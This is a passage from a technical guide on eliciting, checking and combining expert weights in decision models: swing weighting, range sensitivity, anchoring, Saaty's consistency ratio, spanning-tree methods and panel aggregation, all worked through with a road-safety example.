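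Row means need a complete matrix. To allow for missing answers, Dodonov and colleagues recommend a combinatorial method, which calculates weights from every smallest set of comparisons that links all the items, then averages the results. Expert 2's three answers contain three such sets:

- A to B and B to C give 6 : 2 : 1
- A to B and A to C give 3 : 1 : 1
- A to C and B to C give 3 : 2 : 1

The geometric means of these are 3.78 : 1.59 : 1, which gives the same coefficients as before. If the expert had skipped the comparison of A with C, only 6 : 2 : 1 would remain, and the coefficient for speeds would be 0.667 instead of 0.594. Skipping comparisons saves time but makes the result depend more on each remaining answer.

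### Direct rating and swing weighting

For seven sub-goals, comparing every pair takes 21 judgements, while direct rating takes only seven. In direct rating, the expert scores each sub-goal for importance, and the software divides each score by the total. *Prioritising data items for business analytics* (2020), which covers human-resources data, warns that such simple ratings regularly give distorted results, and uses swing weighting instead.

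Swing weighting starts from an imaginary worst case. For the road panel, this would be a city five years from now with the same speeds and junctions as today but 20% more night traffic.

1. The expert chooses the one improvement he or she would make first, and gives it 100 points.
2. The expert scores each of the other improvements relative to the first. Half as much benefit gets 50 points.
3. The software divides each score by the total.

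If an expert gives speeds 100, junctions 50 and night traffic 25, the total is 175 and the coefficients are the same as those from Expert 1's comparisons. *Prioritising data items for business analytics* favours swing weighting because it needs few comparisons and people without special training can follow it. Participants can do it with cards on a large sheet of paper.

Swing weighting asks for each judgement only once, so it doesn't reveal contradictions unless the engineer adds extra questions. The imaginary cases can also be unnatural, with everything but one item in its worst state, as *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021) points out in a study of an invasive species. Its method lets the expert compare more familiar situations and accepts a range of possible weights. On a panel, the experts should agree on which item gets 100 points. *Value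 of agreement in decision analysis* (2020) makes this the first step, so that everyone's scores use the same measure.

### Importance depends on the size of the change

The model can't use an expert's judgement that speeds are more important than junctions unless the expert also says how much each would change. Rebuilding 50 junctions may save more lives than lowering speeds by 1 km/h but fewer than lowering them by 10 km/h. A coefficient therefore always refers to particular changes, from 0 to 1 on each sub-goal's scale.

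Suppose the 12 deaths prevented in the earlier calculation were for a 10 km/h fall in average speeds, and the council now aims for only 5 km/h. If the effect is proportional, lower speeds would prevent 6 deaths. The impacts become 6, 6 and 3, and the coefficient for speeds should drop from 0.571 to 0.4.

People usually adjust their weights too little for this. An index of the adjustment is 1 if the weights change as much as they should and 0 if they don't change at all. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) studied the adjustment in experiments. The index averaged 0.34 and ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, according to Monat's review in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (2009). The problem was worse when people stated ratios directly than when the researchers inferred weights with a regression.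 The Kyiv method also asks for ratios, so it may have the same problem.

Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three other methods, and Monat gives the index values.

| Method | What the expert does | Judgements for seven sub-goals | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | Scores the importance of each item | 7 | 0.12 |
| Swing weighting | Scores improvements on a worst case | 7 | 0.62 |
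| Trade-off weighting | Adjusts one change until it is worth as much as another | 6 | 0.63–0.78 |

Fischer's explanation is that people take more account of the range when they have to compare changes on different attributes. This suggests that pairwise comparison should work better when experts compare two specific changes than when they judge which factor is "more important", the wording of Saaty's scale.

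People may also have a range of their own in mind. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) concluded this in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, where they found that people hardly adjusted their weights to the range. Monat describes six later experiments by Beattie and Baron, in which the range clearly mattered in only one, which used artificial scales for leadership and interpersonal skills that participants couldn't relate to anything they knew. Road experts know a great deal about speeds and junctions, so they may well bring their own ranges to the question.

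Monat illustrates the possible damage with a choice between three cars. The buyer gives price 70% of the weight and fuel economy, performance and style 10% each. The cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and the usual method rescales this $200 range to run from 0 to 10. The cheapest car scores 7 in total and the most expensive scores 3, even though the cheapest is worst or joint worst on everything except price and the most expensive is best. Fully adjusted weights would give price only 18%, and the most expensive car would win by 8.2 to 1.8. With the partial adjustment that Monat calculates for an index of 0.62, the cheapest car still wins, by 5.1 to 4.9. Swing weighting therefore reduces the problem but may not prevent a wrong choice.

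Monat's remedy is to set the ends of each scale from the decision-maker's wider experience, not from the options being compared, so that a $200 difference looks small. People can then use their ordinary sense of importance. This should help when an expert's idea of a normal range matches the scale, but the engineer still has to check that it does.

For the road panel, every question should state both changes in full. The engineer can also repeat a comparison with one change halved. If an expert says that a 10 km/h fall in speeds has twice the impact of safer junctions, then gives the same answer for a 5 km/h fall, the expert is probably rating speed in general rather than the stated change. The engineer can point this out and ask again.

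### Starting points and equal shares

Weights also depend on where the expert starts. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, asked 146 students in Tehran to weight four attributes of city transport. Each student used both swing weighting, which starts with 100 points for the most important attribute, and SMART, a direct rating method that starts with 10 points for the least important. The averages below are for the 108 students whose most and least important attributes were the same under both methods.

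| Attribute | Starting from 10 | Starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.420 | 0.362 |
| Second | 0.306 | 0.283 |
| Third | 0.207 | 0.228 |
| Least important | 0.068 | 0.128 |

This is an example of anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first number they see. When the students started from 10, 55% gave scores below 50, compared with 17% when they started from 100. Adding 10 points to a score of 10 doubles it, while subtracting 10 from 100 changes it by a tenth, so a high starting point leads to more equal weights. In an Internet experiment where people chose their own attributes and options, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen also found that weights depend on the method, apparently because each method encourages people to use different numbers.

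Rezaei and colleagues recommend the best-worst method, in which people compare the most important item with each of the others, then each of the others with the least important one. For seven items, this takes 11 comparisons instead of the 21 needed to compare every pair. Among the 84 students whose top and bottom attributes were the same under all three methods, the best-worst method gave the top attribute an average weight of 0.555 and the bottom one 0.061.

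Nobody knows these students' true weights, so the study can't show that the wider spread is more accurate. In an earlier experiment with known answers, Rezaei found that the other two methods made weights too equal, which gives the best-worst result some support. But 0.555 is about nine times 0.061, and 9 is the top of the best-worst method's usual scale, so the scale could be acting as an anchor.

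Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, tested a similar idea on trade-offs. They asked 336 people to choose between imaginary flats that differed in rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops. Using the most important attribute as the reference for every trade-off, rather than the least important, gave more weight to the most and least important attributes and less to the middle one. Combining both sets of answers gave the top and middle attributes weights in between. This is largely because the combined weights were calculated from the same answers, but a compromise between two opposite errors is still safer than either one alone.

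Equalising bias is the tendency to give every item a similar weight. With four attributes, an equal split is 0.25 each, and the swing weighting averages in the Tehran study are closer to that than those from the other methods. *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2021) used the same transport problem and found less of this bias in the analytic hierarchy process and the best-worst method than in SMART, swing weighting or dividing up a fixed number of points. Arranging the attributes in a hierarchy reduced the bias with all five methods.

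The Kyiv method looks like a good choice here because it combines pairwise comparison with a hierarchy. As a precaution, the road panel could ask each expert to name the largest and smallest impacts first, then compare the others with both. The engineer should also read the resulting coefficients back in plain words, for example "You are saying that lower speeds matter four times as much as the growth in night traffic", and let the expert change the answers. Experts who gave nearly equal answers out of caution may find that the result isn't what they meant.

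### How long each impact takes

The last number for each arrow is its delay, the time between achieving the sub-goal and seeing the effect on the goal above it. It doesn't include the project's own duration. Building a roundabout might take a year, and drivers might need another six months to get used to it. In the Kyiv procedure, the experts who broke down a goal also estimate the delays. Tsyganok and colleagues ask for these estimates to the nearest day.

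Few people could estimate the delay of a road safety measure that precisely. A single date would also be ambiguous, because most effects build up gradually. The engineer could define the delay as the time until half of the full effect is visible, and ask: *Once the 12 junctions are finished, how long will it take for at least half of the reduction in deaths to show up in the yearly figures?* Asking for an earliest, a latest and a most likely date would show how unsure the expert is.

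The estimate of a delay needs to be precise mostly when the effect would arrive near the end of the planning period. If rebuilding the junctions takes three years and the delay is one year, the effect arrives well before the council's five-year deadline, and an error of a month makes no difference. If the delay is two and a half years, the effect arrives six months late and isn't counted. Delays also add up along a path through the graph, so small errors in several of them can change whether a project's effect meets the deadline. The engineer should first ask the experts whether the effect will arrive before the deadline, and spend time on exact dates only when they are unsure.

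Records can sometimes replace judgement here too. In their model of the suspected campaign against the National Academy of Sciences of Ukraine, Dodonov and colleagues set the delays from publication dates. They assigned delays of 9 and 11 months to two bursts of stories about bureaucracy that lasted 9 and 15 days. The road council could likewise use crash records from cities that have rebuilt their junctions, and ask the panel only how its city is likely to differ.

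## Consistency within one expert's estimates

An expert can weight three impacts by making only two comparisons. If A has twice the impact of B, and B has twice the impact of C, then A should have four times the impact of C. Asking the expert to compare A and C directly tests whether the first two estimates are consistent with the third. Nedashkovskaya, in *Decision making during consistent expert estimations of pairwise comparisons*, makes the same point for any number of items, n. With the minimum of n − 1 comparisons, the analyst has to assume that the expert is fully consistent, and checking this requires extra comparisons.

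### Wrong ratios and circular rankings

If A:B means the impact of A divided by the impact of B, an expert's answers are perfectly consistent when, for every three items,

A:C = A:B × B:C

On the road panel, A stands for lower speeds, B for safer junctions and C for no growth in night traffic. Expert 1's answers meet the condition. Expert 2's answers for A:B and B:C imply that A:C is 6, but the expert gave 3. All three of Expert 2's answers fit the order A, B, C, so they conflict only on how much larger A is than C.

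A circular ranking is more serious. If an expert says that A has more impact than B, B more than C, and C more than A, no set of weights can reproduce those answers, even roughly. The expert has either made a mistake or started interpreting the question differently partway through.

Suppose a third expert says that A has three times the impact of B, B three times that of C, and A the same impact as C. The first two answers together put A well above C, but the third puts them level, so the answers are inconsistent even though they don't quite form a full circle. The calculated weights of 0.460, 0.319 and 0.221 hide this problem because they could easily come from a cautious expert who sees no great differences.

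### Saaty's consistency ratio

The usual test comes from the analytic hierarchy process and uses the largest eigenvalue of the comparison matrix. Multiplying the matrix by a suitable set of weights returns the same weights, all enlarged by one factor, and the eigenvalue λ is the largest such factor. For n items it equals n if the answers are perfectly consistent, and is larger if they are not. The software then makes two divisions:

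consistency index = (λ − n)/(n − 1)

consistency ratio = consistency index / random index

The random index is the average consistency index of a large number of matrices filled with random answers. For three items it is about 0.58. A ratio of 0 means perfect consistency, and a ratio of 1 means the answers are as contradictory as random ones are on average. Thomas Saaty considered a ratio of 0.10 or less acceptable. R. W. Saaty (1987), in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process*, says a little more loosely that judgements often need another look when the ratio is appreciably above 0.10.

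With three items, a pocket calculator is enough to find λ, which equals 1 + t^(1/3) + t^(−1/3), where t is the implied value of A:C divided by the stated value.

| Expert | A:B | B:C | A:C implied | A:C stated | λ | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.000 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3.054 | 0.046 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 3.561 | 0.48 |

Expert 2 passes and Expert 3 fails by a wide margin. With three items, the 0.10 limit allows the stated and implied ratios to differ by up to a factor of about 2.8. Expert 3 would have passed by answering 4 for A:C, but not by answering 3.

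An expert can also fail the consistency check because Saaty's scale stops at 9. If they sincerely believe that A has five times the impact of B, and B five times that of C, they should answer 25 for A:C but can only answer 9. The consistency ratio is then 0.101, just over the limit, although their beliefs are consistent. The 10% rule for listing sub-goals mostly prevents this, because C would have only about 3% of the influence and should not be in the group.

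### Finding the answer to ask about

The consistency ratio shows that an expert's answers are inconsistent, but not which answer to ask about. The Kyiv group's check gives more detail by using the combinatorial method's minimal sets of comparisons, which mathematicians call spanning trees. Expert 3's answers contain three of these sets, since any two of the three comparisons fix all the weights.

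| Comparisons used | A : B : C | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A:B and B:C | 9 : 3 : 1 | 0.692 | 0.231 | 0.077 |
| A:B and A:C | 3 : 1 : 3 | 0.429 | 0.143 | 0.429 |
| A:C and B:C | 1 : 3 : 1 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.200 |

Safer junctions have 14%, 23% or 60% of the influence, depending on which answer the engineer ignores. For Expert 2, the same calculation gives between 20% and 33%.

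In a 2017 paper by Tsyganok and colleagues, the software collects the weights from every tree and calculates, for each item, an index from 0 to 1 of how closely they cluster. If the index is 0.7 or lower for any item, the engineer asks an expert to revisit one answer. The software chooses that answer by pooling the weights from all the trees, working out the ratios they imply, and finding the answer furthest from its implied ratio.

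This works well with four or more items. Suppose the panel adds D, better care after a crash. An expert's answers fit weights of 8 : 4 : 2 : 1, except that the expert gave A:D as 1 instead of 8. Four items have 16 spanning trees. The eight that leave out A:D all give exactly 8 : 4 : 2 : 1, and the eight that include it all give other weights, so the engineer knows to ask the expert about A:D.

With three items, one expert's answers can't show which comparison is the outlier. Expert 3's pooled weights imply 1.44 for A:B, 1.44 for B:C and 2.08 for A:C, so all three answers are off by the same factor, 2.08. The published formula uses differences instead of factors and would pick A:B or B:C, but only because the expert answered 3 for those and 1 for A:C. Tsyganok and colleagues pool the whole panel's answers before looking for the outlier. With Experts 1 and 2 included at equal weight, the pooled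 ratio for A:C is about 3.2, and Expert 3's answer of 1 is clearly the furthest off. This identifies an outlier, but it also starts to pull the expert towards the rest of the panel, when the aim here is only to find out what this expert thinks.

A simpler approach is to show Expert 3 all three answers together: *You said that lower speeds have more impact than safer junctions, and that safer junctions have more impact than holding night traffic steady. You also said that lower speeds and holding night traffic steady have equal impact. Would you change any of these?* The engineer should not mention that 9 would make the answers consistent, because the expert might accept it without reconsidering them.

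If the expert decides that A:C was the slip and changes it to 5, the consistency ratio falls to 0.033. The three trees now give B a weight between 0.217 and 0.333. The final weights change from 0.460, 0.319 and 0.221 to 0.637, 0.258 and 0.105, so revising one answer changes the coefficient for lower speeds by more than a third.

A set of n items has n^(n−2) spanning trees, so seven sub-goals have 16,807. Software should handle them, but the expert still sees only one question at a time.

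Another option is to prevent contradictions while the expert is answering. Temesi reviews the difficulties of measuring inconsistency, setting a threshold and correcting the answers, and demonstrates a questioning procedure that accepts only consistent values at each step. This avoids going back to the expert later, but a mistake in an early answer restricts the later ones. The finished matrix then looks perfect, and the extra comparisons can no longer reveal the mistake.

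### Linking the threshold to the error in the weights

Saaty's limit compares the consistency of an expert's answers with that of random answers. It doesn't measure how inaccurate the weights might be, which the council needs to know. A council choosing between two projects with similar ratings needs more accurate weights than one that only wants to know whether speeds matter more than junctions.

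In 2024, Tsyganok, Olenko, Roik and Vlasenko used a simulation to connect the two:

1. They started with a set of weights, treated them as true, and calculated the perfectly consistent comparisons that the weights imply.
2. They distorted these comparisons to imitate an expert's errors, and set a limit on how far any resulting weight could be from its true value.
3. Within that limit, they searched for the least consistent set of comparisons.
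4. They took its consistency index as the threshold for that limit.

On their index, unlike Saaty's ratio, higher values mean better consistency.

| Tolerated error in a weight | Lowest acceptable index |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.94 |
| 20% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.76 |

The errors are relative, so a 10% error in a coefficient of 0.30 would put it at 0.27 or 0.33. The council can choose how large an error it will accept and look up the corresponding threshold, which is clearly better than using one limit for every purpose.

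The thresholds are more useful for rejecting answers than for approving them. If an expert's index is below 0.87, the answers are less consistent than any the search found with errors of up to 20%, so at least one weight is probably off by more than 20%. An index above 0.87 doesn't show that the errors are below 20%, because an expert can be wrong about everything and still be perfectly consistent.

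The simulation also assumes that true weights exist. Tsyganok and colleagues made the same assumption in 2017 when they argued that experts in weakly structured domains need to improve their consistency because there is some "ground truth" behind their comparisons. This is reasonable for road deaths, since lower speeds would prevent a definite number of deaths even if nobody knows it. It is harder to accept for a goal such as state security, where two well-informed people may disagree about what counts as success. Their answers can still be more or less coherent, but "a 20% error" has no clear meaning.

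### How the questions affect consistency

Porplenko, Kadenko and colleagues (2020) argue in *Experimental Research of Impact of Order of Pairwise Alternative Comparisons* that the order of the questions influences the answers. The Kyiv group recommends starting with the items that are furthest apart. The expert first ranks the items roughly, then compares the top item with the bottom one. The expert next compares the top item with the second from bottom, and the second from top with the bottom, and leaves neighbours in the ranking until last.

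To test this, the researchers asked each respondent to choose a problem, name five to seven criteria for it, and compare the criteria three times, in a different order each time. The respondents then ranked three bar charts of the resulting weights by how well they matched their own opinion. Andriichuk, Tsyganok and Kadenko give the results for 77 respondents in *Reduction of the Number of Expert Pair-wise Comparisons During Decision Support*.

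| Order of comparisons | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furthest apart first | 43 | 20 | 14 |
| Random | 13 | 38 | 26 |
| Closest together first | 21 | 19 | 37 |

If the order made no difference, each chart should have come first about 26 times, so 43 is a substantial lead. *Reducing the Number of Expert Pair-wise Comparisons During Decision Support Using AHP* (2020), a short paper on the same experiment, reports that the random order came first in 26% of cases and the reverse order in 18%. The correct figures are 17% and 27%. The 26% and 18% are the shares of respondents who ranked the recommended order second and third.

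There are reasons for caution. If all the respondents began with the recommended order, they may simply have been less tired in that round. In the pilot, the researchers kept only 33 of 61 rankings after screening, according to figures that Andriichuk, Kadenko and Florek-Paszkowska repeat in a later paper. The result could depend on which rankings they dropped. The respondents were also judging which chart looked right to them, which is a fair test for personal priorities but a weaker one for causes of road deaths.

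A follow-up, *Significance of the Order of Pairwise Comparisons in AHP* (2022), found that consistency ratios were usually slightly lower with the recommended order. However, it had too little data for firm statistical conclusions, and the ratios were often above 0.10 anyway. Changing the order takes no extra work once the expert has ranked the items, so the road panel might as well use the recommended one.

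The order of the two items in a question may also affect the expert's answer. *Incorporating within-pair order effects in the analytic hierarchy process* treats this effect as a distortion to remove before calculating weights. The engineer can reduce it by varying which item comes first.

The type of answer also affects consistency. Cavallo, Ishizaka and colleagues, in *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*, had 120 architecture students in Naples compare universities, with separate groups giving ratios, differences or degrees of preference between 0 and 1. The students who gave differences were the least consistent, which lends some support to the Kyiv group's use of ratios.

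### Consistent but wrong

More consistent answers aren't necessarily more accurate. Even *Inconsistency Ratio*, a help page for Comparion, a software package based on Saaty's method, warns that some people are perfectly consistent and always wrong. It compares the ratio to body temperature, where a high reading is a sign of trouble but a normal one doesn't prove that the patient is healthy.

Greater consistency does not always mean greater accuracy. *Reducing the Number of Expert Pair-wise Comparisons* summarises experiments by Wedley (2009) in which people compared measurable quantities, such as the lengths of lines. Making only the minimum number of comparisons guarantees perfect consistency, but as people made more, consistency gradually fell while accuracy at first improved and only later declined.

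The argument for checking an expert's estimates for consistency is that contradictory estimates cannot all be right. If an expert puts the ratios A:B and B:C at 3 each, then A:C should be 9, and if the expert puts it at 1, at least one of the three estimates is wrong. This holds wherever a true ratio exists. It justifies asking the expert again, but not preferring the most consistent expert on the panel.

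Experts might also change their answers just to pass the software's consistency check. Linares (2009), in *Are inconsistent decisions better?*, tested what happens when software makes the changes itself. According to Cavallo and colleagues, 18 students ranked cars with the analytic hierarchy process, then an algorithm removed the inconsistencies and produced a new ranking. Most of the students said the new ranking did not represent their preferences any better. The study is small and concerns tastes, which have no correct answer. It is also evidence against automatic correction more than against asking experts to revise their own answers, because the algorithm had no information about which answer each student would have wanted to change.

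Automatic correction can also help a dishonest expert. Oletsky and Dosyn consider one who wants to promote an option without openly claiming that it is better. Suppose a seller of speed cameras says that safer junctions have twice the impact of lower speeds, which sounds impartial. The seller then says that lower speeds have nine times the impact of night traffic, but that safer junctions have only twice the impact of night traffic. The calculated weights are 0.456 for speeds and 0.438 for junctions, so lower speeds rank first. The consistency ratio is 0.48, the same as Expert 3's, so the check detects the inconsistency. But if the software corrects the matrix to fit the weights, it will replace the seller's stated preference for junctions with a slight preference for speeds and remove the evidence. It is better to ask the seller to explain the inconsistency.

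### When the weights contradict the answers

In the camera example, the weights reverse one of the expert's judgments. In *A critical analysis of the eigenvalue method used to derive priorities*, Bana e Costa and Vansnick (2008) consider this kind of result a fundamental weakness of Saaty's method. They propose a condition of order preservation with two parts. If an expert says that A is larger than B, A's weight should be larger than B's. And if the expert says that A exceeds B by more than C exceeds D, the ratio of A's weight to B's should be larger than the ratio of C's to D's.

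One of their examples has four items. The expert judges item 1 to be 2.5, 4 and 9.5 times items 2, 3 and 4, item 2 to be 3 and 6.5 times items 3 and 4, and item 3 to be 5 times item 4. Saaty's calculation gives weights of 0.533, 0.287, 0.139 and 0.041. The expert's ratio of item 3 to item 4 (5) is higher than the ratio of item 1 to item 3 (4), but the weights reverse that order, giving 3.4 and 3.8. Weights of 0.48, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.04 would have kept all the expert's ratios in order. The consistency ratio is only 0.05, so nobody would have asked the expert to reconsider.

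In another of their examples, the ratio is even lower, at 0.03, but no weights can satisfy the condition. The consistency ratio therefore doesn't show whether the expert's order can be preserved. The criticism also applies to the geometric mean, because Bana e Costa and Vansnick direct it at any calculation that does not incorporate the condition.

Korhonen (2008), in *Setting "Condition of Order Preservation" Requirements for the Priority Vector Estimate*, replies that the condition takes into account only the direct answer to each question and ignores what the other answers imply. In the example above, the expert said that item 3 is 5 times item 4. But the expert also said that item 1 is 9.5 times item 4 and 4 times item 3, which implies that item 3 is only 2.4 times item 4. The comparisons with item 2 imply 2.2, so 3.4 is a sensible compromise. Korhonen adds that a contradiction does not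 show which answer is furthest from what the person really thinks, so there is no reason to give the direct one priority.

Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, defend the method on similar grounds. The condition always holds when answers are consistent, and they think a small amount of inconsistency is a normal part of judgement. In their view, imposing the condition means adjusting people's judgements without asking whether they agree.

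A case that Bana e Costa and Vansnick use against them also provides some evidence for their side. Saaty tested his method on comparisons of seven countries' national incomes. The resulting weights break the condition five times but, as Bana e Costa and Vansnick acknowledge, are remarkably close to the real figures. Breaking the condition did not prevent accurate weights here, although this doesn't show that keeping it would have made the weights worse.

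Reversals of a stated preference are fairly common in simulations. Mazurek and Kułakowski (2019), in *Satisfaction of the Condition of Order Preservation*, generated random weights for three to nine items, calculated the pairwise comparisons from them, and multiplied each comparison by a random error of up to a factor of four. When the consistency index was below 0.10, the weights derived from these comparisons preserved the stated order for about 90% of pairs. Above 0.10, they preserved it for between 81% and 87%. Saaty's eigenvector and the geometric mean gave almost identical results, so switching between them would not help.

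The simulated comparisons could take any value, including ratios such as 1.05 that a small error can reverse. On a whole-number scale the smallest preference is 2, so a reversal takes a larger error. With three items, the weights can then reverse an answer only if the consistency ratio is above 0.43. For more than three items, Mazurek and Kułakowski's rule guarantees that the weights keep the order of two items if the stated ratio between them is larger than the worst factor by which any three of the expert's answers contradict each other. Expert 2's worst factor is 2, and the expert said A has three times the impact of B, so the weights will rank A above B.

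Both sides of the dispute allow for consulting the expert. Bana e Costa and Vansnick want the analyst to discuss impossible cases with the expert before proposing any weights, and Saaty and colleagues object to changes the expert has not approved. The software could list every pair whose order the weights reverse, and the engineer could read these pairs back to the expert along with the other answers that caused the reversal. If the expert stands by all the answers, the engineer should keep them, record the contradiction, and test whether it changes the ranking of projects.

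## Combining the experts' estimates and handling disagreement

Once each expert's comparisons are consistent enough, the knowledge engineer has one set of coefficients per expert and must combine them into a single set for the model. Some differences between experts are random error, which averaging reduces. Others arise because the experts know different things or understood the question differently, and an average can hide both.

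### Pooling comparisons or pooling weights

*Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Forman and Peniwati, 1996) discusses two common ways to combine estimates. The engineer can pool the experts' answers to each question and calculate weights from the group matrix, or calculate weights from each expert's answers and then pool the weights.

On the road panel, Expert 3 has now changed A:C from 1 to 5. The last row pools the three experts' comparisons.

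| | A:B | B:C | A:C | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| Expert 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.594 | 0.249 | 0.157 |
| Expert 3, revised | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0.637 | 0.258 | 0.105 |
| Group | 2.62 | 2.29 | 3.91 | 0.602 | 0.265 | 0.133 |

For A:B, the software multiplies the experts' ratios of 2, 3 and 3 and takes the cube root, 2.62. Pooling the experts' weights by geometric mean and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives exactly the same final weights as pooling their comparisons this way. The two methods always agree within one group of sub-goals if the weights come from row geometric means and nobody has skipped a comparison. An ordinary average of the weights is also close in this example, at 0.601, 0.264 and 0.135.

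Taking an ordinary average of the comparisons themselves would be a mistake, because the result would depend on whether the engineer records the answers as A:B or B:A. Forman and Peniwati cite a 1983 proof by Aczél and Saaty that only the geometric mean avoids this problem and also meets two other conditions. If all the experts give the same ratio, the group ratio must equal it, and if each expert's ratio for one pair is t times their ratio for another, the group ratio must also be t times as large.

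Another reason to use the geometric mean is that a few huge guesses affect it much less than they affect an ordinary average. In an experiment with 32 factual questions, *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* found that first guesses had a long tail of very high values. For 84% of the questions, the logarithms of the guesses did not differ significantly from a normal distribution.

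One extreme ratio can still outweigh the rest of the panel. In an example from Forman and Peniwati, three people compare two options on three equally important criteria. The numbers below are the ratios of option 1 to option 2.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Overall weight of option 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/9 | 0.26 |
| Person 2 | 1/2 | 99 | 1/9 | 0.47 |
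| Person 3 | 99 | 1/2 | 1/9 | 0.47 |
| Pooled comparisons | 2.91 | 2.91 | 1/9 | 0.53 |

All three people prefer option 2, yet the pooled comparisons favour option 1. Pooling the overall weights would avoid this, because any average of option 1's weights (0.26, 0.47 and 0.47) is below 0.5. A narrower scale would also avoid it in this case. If the extreme answers were 9 instead of 99, option 1 would get only 0.41.

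Forman and Peniwati recommend pooling comparisons when the members give up their own preferences and act as one body, and pooling overall weights when each person acts independently. A road panel falls between these cases because its members estimate the same facts but do so as individual experts. The Kyiv procedure often rules out the second option, because experts estimate only the branches they know and so have no overall ratings to pool. If some experts have covered every branch, the engineer can calculate project ratings from each one's answers alone. If all of these experts rate a roundabout above a camera programme and the model does the opposite, the council should ask for a very good explanation.

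### Contradictions that disappear in the average

Before Expert 3's revision, the group weights were 0.543, 0.285 and 0.172. The consistency ratio of the group matrix was 0.09, which is below Saaty's limit of 0.10, although Expert 3's own ratio was 0.48.

This happens because pooling averages the contradictions too. The implied value of A:C differed from the stated one by a factor of 1 for Expert 1, 2 for Expert 2 and 9 for Expert 3. The factor for the group matrix is the geometric mean of these, 2.62, which is within the limit of about 2.8 for three items. Contradictions in opposite directions can cancel out completely. A good consistency ratio for the group doesn't show that any of the experts was consistent, so the engineer has to check each expert's matrix before pooling.

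### The combinatorial method for a whole panel

In 2017, Tsyganok and colleagues extended the combinatorial method to panels by using the spanning trees, or minimal sets of comparisons, of every expert:

1. The software converts all the answers to the most detailed scale that anyone used.
2. It calculates a set of weights from every tree in every expert's matrix. Three complete matrices with three items give nine sets.
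3. It compares the ratios that each tree implies with the answers of every expert on the panel, including the one whose tree it is, and gives each comparison a rating.
4. It takes the geometric mean of all the sets, giving more weight to those with higher ratings.

A later version of the rating is

R = (cₖ × cₗ × sₖ × sₗ) / ln(D + e − 1)

Here the software compares expert k's tree with expert l's answers. The c terms are the two experts' competence scores, the s terms measure how detailed their scales are, and e is about 2.718. D is the product of the factors by which the tree's ratios differ from expert l's answers. If the ratios match the answers, D and the logarithm are both 1, so the rating depends only on competence and scale.

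If we apply the ratings to the road panel's answers from before the revision, with equal competence and scales, Expert 1 gets 42% of the total weight, Expert 2 gets 36% and Expert 3 gets 22%. The coefficients become 0.563, 0.278 and 0.159. This weighting raises the coefficient for lower speeds from 0.543 to 0.563. Asking Expert 3 again was much more effective, because the expert corrected one answer and the coefficient rose to 0.602.

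The method can handle missing answers. Suppose there are four items and three experts, and one expert compares only A with B, another only B with C, and the third only C with D. Together these answers form a tree, so the software can calculate weights, though it has no extra comparisons to check them against. Tsyganok and colleagues recommend having at least one tree from each expert.

Experts who skip comparisons have fewer trees and so less influence. With four items, skipping one comparison halves the number of trees, so the expert has half as much influence before the ratings are applied. With seven items, skipping one removes only two sevenths of the trees.

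Without the ratings, the software doesn't need to list the trees at all to find the weights. Bozóki and Tsyganok (2017), in *The (logarithmic) least squares optimality of the arithmetic (geometric) mean*, proved that the plain geometric mean over all the trees in a matrix gives the weights that minimise

Σ [ln aᵢⱼ − ln(wᵢ/wⱼ)]²

where aᵢⱼ is a stated ratio, wᵢ/wⱼ is the ratio of the final weights, and the sum covers every comparison the expert made. Other researchers had already proved this for complete matrices. The new proof also covers matrices with missing answers, for which the software only has to solve a small set of linear equations.

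With ratings, the number of trees can become a problem, since nine sub-goals give each expert about 4.8 million. Tsyganok and Mulesa (2026), in *Combinatorial and Sampling Approaches to Determining the Priority Vector*, propose drawing trees at random until the margin of error for every weight is small enough. If a weight typically varies by 0.1 from tree to tree, about 400 random trees are enough to estimate its average to within 0.01, with 95% confidence. They describe the method for a plain average of the weights and leave testing to later work. The margin covers only the error from sampling the trees, not the experts' own errors.

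### Whether the ratings help

Kadenko and Tsyganok tested the ratings on questions with known answers in *Comparing Efficiency of Expert Data Aggregation Methods* (2019). In 18 sessions, people compared seven figures by how many coloured pixels each contained. The researchers formed all 816 possible groups of three sessions and pooled each group's answers with and without the ratings.

| | Without ratings | With ratings |
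|---|---|---|
| Average error | 12.7% | 13.0% |
| Smallest group error | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| Largest group error | 38.0% | 38.4% |

Neither version was clearly better. The ratings helped when most of the comparisons were accurate, but when most were wrong in a consistent way, the ratings moved the result further towards the wrong comparisons.

Kadenko and Tsyganok concluded that real answers are unsuitable for this test because the result depends mainly on how accurate the people are. They ran simulations instead, distorting correct comparisons by up to a set percentage and searching for the worst resulting error. The version with ratings did better. The simulations covered only single experts, mostly comparing differences rather than ratios, so they didn't test how the ratings work on a panel.

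The experiment with real people seems more relevant to a council than the simulation. The simulation starts with correct comparisons and distorts them, so comparisons that fit together are more likely to be accurate. Real experts can share a mistake, in which case their agreement is not evidence of accuracy. The experiment's 816 groups overlap heavily because they come from only 18 sessions, so a difference of 0.3 percentage points means little. Still, the experiment gives no reason to prefer the more complicated formula.

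### Measuring agreement

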